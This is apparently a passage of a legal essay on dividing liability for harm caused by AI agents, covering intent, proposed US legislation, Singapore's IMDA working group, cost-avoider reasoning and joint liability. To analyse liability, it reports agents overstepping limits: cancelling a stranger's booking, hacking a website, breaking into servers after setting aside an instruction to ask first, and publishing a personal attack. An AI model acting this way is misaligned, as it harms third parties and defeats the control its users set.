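In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intent, people may escape it by using software that has none. They propose that courts instead judge AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that it intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people and companies who design, deploy and use the software would bear the liability.

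Under this presumption, a court could find the intent missing from the rival's claim against the florist. The agent had the order on its screen and cancelled it, so the court could presume that it meant to disrupt the contract. The rival would still have to establish whether the florist or the developer should be liable.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation to explain why dropping the intent requirement may be fair. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This rule keeps people from being afraid to discuss public issues, and Ayres and Balkin point out that software feels no such fear. But developers do fear lawsuits, and a developer facing many of them might train its model to refuse questions about politicians, so users would lose useful answers.

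The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects to treating AI as if it had duties or intentions. It argues that likening AI conduct to human conduct may obscure real differences, so it would be better to give AI systems legal duties of their own. But even if AI systems had such duties, the rival shop would still need to sue somebody who could pay.

In criminal cases, the presumption would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The state has to prove intent when it is part of the crime. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is therefore much less open to constitutional challenge as a basis for compensation than for prison sentences, unless a legislature creates an offence that does not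 require intent.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to cover both operators and developers of agents. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, although LaCasse described it the next day as a plan.

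*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main terms of a proposed US bill. Operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both groups, including for attempts and conspiracies.

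Roll Call, which covered Hawley's plans before the announcement, described a different standard, under which developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The "should have known" standard in 葉's account is one of negligence, so under it a developer could commit a crime by being careless. American law does punish some careless conduct, such as negligent homicide, but usually only when it falls far below reasonable care. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

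Stanciuc summarises the developer's duty as putting "reasonable limits" on a model's hacking skills, but neither account defines those limits. Unless the bill does, courts would probably consider the same questions as in negligence cases, such as what a safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. Filters, isolated tests and monitoring would be obvious safeguards to consider. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download would find the duty harder to meet, because users can remove the safeguards.

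In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both operator and developer, and it knew that its agents could hack because it was measuring how well they did so. The case against it as a developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The florist would probably not be liable as an operator, since nothing had suggested that the agent would break into an account. The agent's developer might be liable, because almost any agent that can write code can also look for flaws in a website. If so, the rival shop could recover without proving that anyone intended the hack, provided its losses were large enough.

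In early December, House Democrats called for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The Republicans' complaint is weak when nobody directed the hack. President Trump had already told prosecutors in June to prioritise hacking cases involving AI agents. But his order did not expand the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Alston & Bird points out, so prosecutors still have to find a person who intended the access.

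## How the cost is divided among developer, deployer and user

If a court finds that several people carelessly caused harm, it has to decide how much each of them pays. Many lawyers and economists start from Guido Calabresi's principle, set out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the cost should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test. A court would ask who was best placed to decide whether a precaution was worth taking and to act on that decision, rather than deciding the question itself as it does in negligence. That party would pay for any accidents it chose not to prevent.

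The developer, the deployer or the user of an AI agent could be the cheapest avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 50,000 businesses use a purchasing agent that sometimes cancels other shops' orders. The developer can add a confirmation step for $500,000 a year, or $10 per business. A business could get similar protection by spending $50 of staff time on the agent's permissions, or its users could check every task at a cost of $200. The developer is the cheapest avoider here because it can spread the cost of one fix over all its customers.

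If a florist gives the agent the wholesaler's administrator password, the florist, as deployer, is the cheapest avoider, because the developer would have to inspect every customer's setup to find such mistakes. The user may be the cheapest avoider when a particular request creates the danger. For example, a shop assistant who asks for a delivery slot that is already full can add a sentence telling the agent to leave other people's bookings alone.

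The principle works less well when preventing an accident takes several precautions. If the developer always paid, the florist would have little reason to remove the password. This is one reason courts usually divide the cost by fault instead of choosing a single payer.

Contracts can also shift the cost. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will move a cost to whoever can best avoid it, wherever the law first puts it. A large developer and a large deployer might do this, but a stranger harmed by their agent has no part in the bargain. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) accordingly treats liability to people who chose to rely on an agent separately from what developers and deployers owe outsiders.

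### Singapore's map of the parties

An AI agent often involves more parties than a developer, a deployer and a user. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) comes from a working group convened by IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, with more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. It distinguishes the company that trains the model from those that supply its tools, run the platform for building agents, and sell the finished agent. Companies further from the customer can change the agent's basic behaviour more but know less about how people will use it.

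The group tested its map on an invented case similar to the Melbourne one. Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has also told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. The cloud company that stores her personal details is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into its servers, which causes further disruption and exposes other customers' data. According to its written reasoning, the agent would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

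The group then asked what each party could have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions more reliably and warned others where it didn't. The company that sold Alice the agent could have tested it for illegal behaviour and built in approvals. The supplier of the browser tool is harder to blame, because the tool correctly carried out the model's clicks. Members suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted whether such a person should have to watch an agent constantly. She appears to have done more than the Melbourne man, so a court that excused her could still make him pay part of the cost.

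IMDA reports that most members thought existing common law could handle many cases. They also accepted that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care. To cover that possibility, they considered making a defined group of companies strictly liable together. The victim could claim from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to their responsibility, including how much control each had. Some members objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. That objection is weaker against this version, because a careless company would owe the group a larger share.

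### Automated and autonomous AI

*Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, a 2021 law review comment by Shrestha, would divide the cost according to how the machine made its decision. Automated AI, such as a thermostat that turns on the cooling above 75°F, follows rules that people wrote. If it causes harm, courts can apply ordinary product liability and negligence law. Autonomous AI learns from data and chooses its own means, so people influence its decisions without designing them.

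In a case involving autonomous AI, a court would weigh whether the harm was foreseeable, what precautions the manufacturer and user took, how long each had controlled and trained the system, and what risks were customary in that industry and place. In Shrestha's example, an AI doctor that has been learning at the same hospital for twenty years gives a coma patient a fatal overdose. The hospital bears most of the cost because it influenced the AI for longer than the manufacturer did and could have had human doctors approve unusual doses. If the overdose had happened a few weeks after delivery, the manufacturer's long period of control would have counted against the manufacturer.

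The Melbourne agent is autonomous in this sense because it chose the cancellation itself. But how long someone has controlled such an agent is a poor measure of their influence over it. A language model does not usually retrain itself on one customer's tasks, so a user who has had an agent for a year may have affected its behaviour only through instructions and saved notes. Shrestha also expected courts to need the four factors only rarely, since most AI in 2021 was automated. Agents that choose their own methods are now common, so the exception would cover many disputed cases.

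### Two ways to trace the cancellation

A more detailed method looks at each step of the interaction between the person and the agent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something nobody asked for.

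Courts would classify the harmful step by putting four questions to the agent's log. Applied to the Melbourne cancellation, they give these answers:

| Question | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| Did a person set a goal? | Yes, to get into the class |
| Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful one? | Probably, since removing someone moved him up the queue |
| Was the step within the permissions granted? | Unclear, but nothing suggests that he allowed it |
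| Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking? | Yes, it affected a stranger and the agent could not undo it |

This makes the cancellation an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Yao treats such means like the work of an independent contractor, for which the customer is not normally liable. Liability should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom. The Melbourne man therefore has a good defence as user, but he could still be liable as deployer because he also set the agent up.

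If the log did not connect the cancellation to the user's goal, Yao would call the cancellation autonomous drift and compare it to an employee's frolic. The user would no longer be liable for the agent's action, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. Liability would then depend largely on whether a court saw a chain of reasoning in the log. The comparison to a frolic is doubtful, since DeMott had good reasons for denying users that defence when their programs malfunction.

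In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang represent an incident as a graph. The points are people, companies and AI agents, and the arrows show how they influenced one another, for example through a design choice or an instruction. A court would label each arrow heavy, moderate or light. An influence gets more weight if it gave the agent a legally dubious goal, if the harm was foreseeable, or if it reflects poor safeguards. Since the agent cannot be liable, the court would follow the arrows back to the people and companies that influenced it.

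In the main example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. The developer bears a large share of the responsibility if it rewarded speed over legal compliance and ignored warnings in the system's logs. The user's share is small if the request was innocent, but large if the user told the agent to get past a competitor's access restrictions. The developer's share increases if the software never told the user about the extra agents.

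The Melbourne graph would need at least four arrows.

| Influence | What would make it heavy | What the published accounts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training of Claude | Tests showing that the model exploits flaws at strangers' expense | Unknown |
| OpenClaw's software | A decision to let agents make irreversible changes without asking | Unknown |
| The user's setup and requests | Knowing that the agent might remove somebody | Light if the cancellation came first, otherwise moderate |
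| The booking company's missing identity check | Knowing about the flaw and leaving it | Moderate, or heavy if it knew |

The graph makes it harder to overlook the booking company, which is neither developer, deployer nor user. But the person drawing it can still leave someone out. Mukherjee and Chang apply their method to an October 2023 accident in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. They treat Cruise and its driving software as the key points, although another driver had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the car's path. A court dividing the cost would have to give that driver a share.

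Neither framework produces percentages by itself. Mukherjee and Chang would allow a court to use numbers from 1 to 5 instead of labels. If the court scored the developer 5, the deployer 3 and the user 2, and divided the loss in proportion, they would pay 50%, 30% and 20%. The method includes no justification for making a party scored 5 pay exactly two and a half times as much as a party scored 2. Juries have the same difficulty when they divide fault between two drivers, but courts accept their estimates.

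### When the user cannot pay

Suppose a court awards $100,000, divided according to those shares, and the user is insolvent. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The victim collects $50,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the deployer, but does not recover the user's $20,000.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from either the developer or the deployer. Whichever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. If the law divides the user's share between them in proportion to their fault, the developer bears $12,500 of it and the deployer $7,500. Without such a rule, whichever paid the victim bears the whole $20,000.

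In this example, the contract also includes an indemnity, a promise by the deployer to reimburse the developer for whatever it has to pay. American courts usually require clear wording before they apply such a promise to the developer's own negligence, but here the wording is clear and the deployer is solvent.

| Rule | Victim collects | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
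| Several-only | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several | $100,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| Several-only, with indemnity | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several, with indemnity | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

The indemnity can reduce what the victim collects only if the deployer cannot pay everything it owes. Under several-only liability and without the indemnity, a deployer with only $40,000 could pay its own $30,000 share in full. With the indemnity, the developer also claims $50,000 from the deployer. If the $40,000 is split in proportion to the two claims, the victim gets $15,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000, and $65,000 in total. Under joint and several liability, the victim would still collect everything from the developer, which could recover at most $40,000 from the deployer.

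The rule depends on the place and the type of loss. English law generally makes people who cause the same damage jointly and severally liable. Victoria uses several-only liability for negligence claims over financial loss or property damage, but not for personal injury. The displaced gym-goer in Melbourne would therefore have to pursue each defendant for its own share. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if it is more than 50% responsible, so the developer in the example, at exactly 50%, would owe only its share.

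Defendants reasonably object that joint liability can make a company that was 5% at fault pay the whole sum because it is the only one with money. A threshold like the one in Texas deals with this problem. But somebody has to bear the insolvent user's share, and the victim is usually the worst choice, because a stranger cannot choose who runs the agent that harms them. A developer or deployer can refuse risky customers, require them to insure or raise its prices.

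Indemnities also affect how careful each party is. In the example, the developer was half at fault but ends up paying nothing, so it has less reason to fix its agent. A large deployer might demand a lower price in return or insist on the fix, but small businesses and consumers often have to accept the standard terms. IMDA warns that each company in the chain could disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with nearly all the risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already limits unreasonable indemnities from consumers, and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would cancel indemnities that protect frontier developers.

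### Altered models, interacting agents and missing owners

The cost is harder to divide when someone has altered the model. A developer can cut off a dangerous customer if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Suppose a start-up downloads such a model, removes the training that makes it ask before deleting files, and sells the result as an office agent. If the agent deletes a stranger's files, the start-up should bear most of the cost because it could have prevented the harm at the least expense.

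The answer changes if the start-up altered only the agent's writing style and the original model already deleted files without asking. Courts should therefore ask whether the alteration affected the behaviour that caused the damage. Open weights make this easier to test, because the victim's expert can download the original model and give it the same task. The original developer may still deserve a share of the liability if it knew that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few dollars.

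Interactions between agents can also cause harm even when each owner behaved sensibly. For example, a florist's agent might ask a wholesaler's scheduling agent for any earlier delivery, and the scheduling agent might cancel another shop's order to make room. American law holds people liable together if they act on a common plan or knowingly help each other do wrong, but here neither owner knew what the agents had arranged. A court would have to find that one or both had been careless. The wholesaler could probably prevent the harm at lower cost than the florist, because it runs the system the agents use and could stop one customer's request from changing another's order.

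If two parties were careless and either could have caused the damage, the victim might not know which one did. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a companion, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove the shot was not his. The same rule would suit a case where two businesses both gave agents unsafe access to a database and one of the agents deleted it.

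Sometimes the person harmed cannot find an operator to sue. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it write blog posts without reviewing them. The operator later came forward, but might otherwise have been impossible to find.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standards agents use to connect to other systems can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person, and says that organisations should admit only registered agents. Such a register would help a victim find a defendant, but people could still run unregistered agents, so its usefulness would depend largely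 on whether websites turned those agents away.

A website that can easily block unregistered agents might be the party able to prevent harm to its own customers at the lowest cost. Requiring this of a bank would be reasonable, but it would be a heavy demand on a gym, and it might also block people who use assistive software. Victims of untraceable agents will probably also need a compensation fund like the one Britain has for victims of untraced drivers.

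California's Supreme Court tried another solution in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy could not tell which company had made it, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Dividing liability this way would be less fair to AI developers, because some models misbehave many times more often than others, whereas the drug was essentially the same whoever made it.

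An untraceable operator can affect how much the other defendants pay. In Victoria, a court dividing financial loss generally cannot assign a share to someone who is not a party to the case, so the known defendants cannot reduce their shares by blaming the missing operator. In New South Wales, a court may take the missing operator's responsibility into account, and the victim may then be unable to recover that share of the loss.

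When one company is developer, deployer and user, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face, most of these problems disappear. The company cannot use an indemnity to shift the cost between its own roles, or blame a careless customer for the task. But it may still try to share the cost with Hugging Face and the customers whose exposed credentials its agents used. A court might assign them a small share for carelessness, but it would be strange to let the company whose agents broke in pass much of the cost to the victims.

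### Logs, and who pays when they are missing

Dividing the cost requires a record of what happened. Yao proposes that developers and deployers keep records that nobody can secretly alter, covering the user's instructions, the agent's actions and permissions, and any approvals. In the Melbourne case, the timestamps alone would show whether the agent cancelled the reservation before or after the man asked to move up. The record would also need to identify the model version, the software around it, any further agents it created, and the person or company responsible for each.

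The agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than the commands it sent, so courts should give the commands more weight. In Alice's case, the reasoning suggests that a stronger warning from her would have made no difference, because the agent had already set her instruction aside. But IMDA cautions that such explanations do not always match how the model reached its decision.

When records are missing, Yao would let courts assume that the records would have hurt the case of whoever controlled the logging, or make that party prove its case. This is fair to a business that switched its logs off. Suppose the evidence in the $100,000 case shows that the developer was 50% at fault, but the deployer kept no log that could separate its own share from the user's. The deployer could have to pay both shares, a total of $50,000, and the user's insolvency would no longer cost the victim anything.

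Courts should apply the rule more carefully when a private person runs the agent. OpenClaw works on the user's device, so the Melbourne man may hold the fullest record of what his agent did. If he deleted it after learning of the dispute, he should bear the consequences. If the software never kept a usable record, its makers could have fixed that far more cheaply than he could, since one default setting would serve every user. But OpenClaw is free, and a court that shifted the burden to its makers might find no one able to pay.
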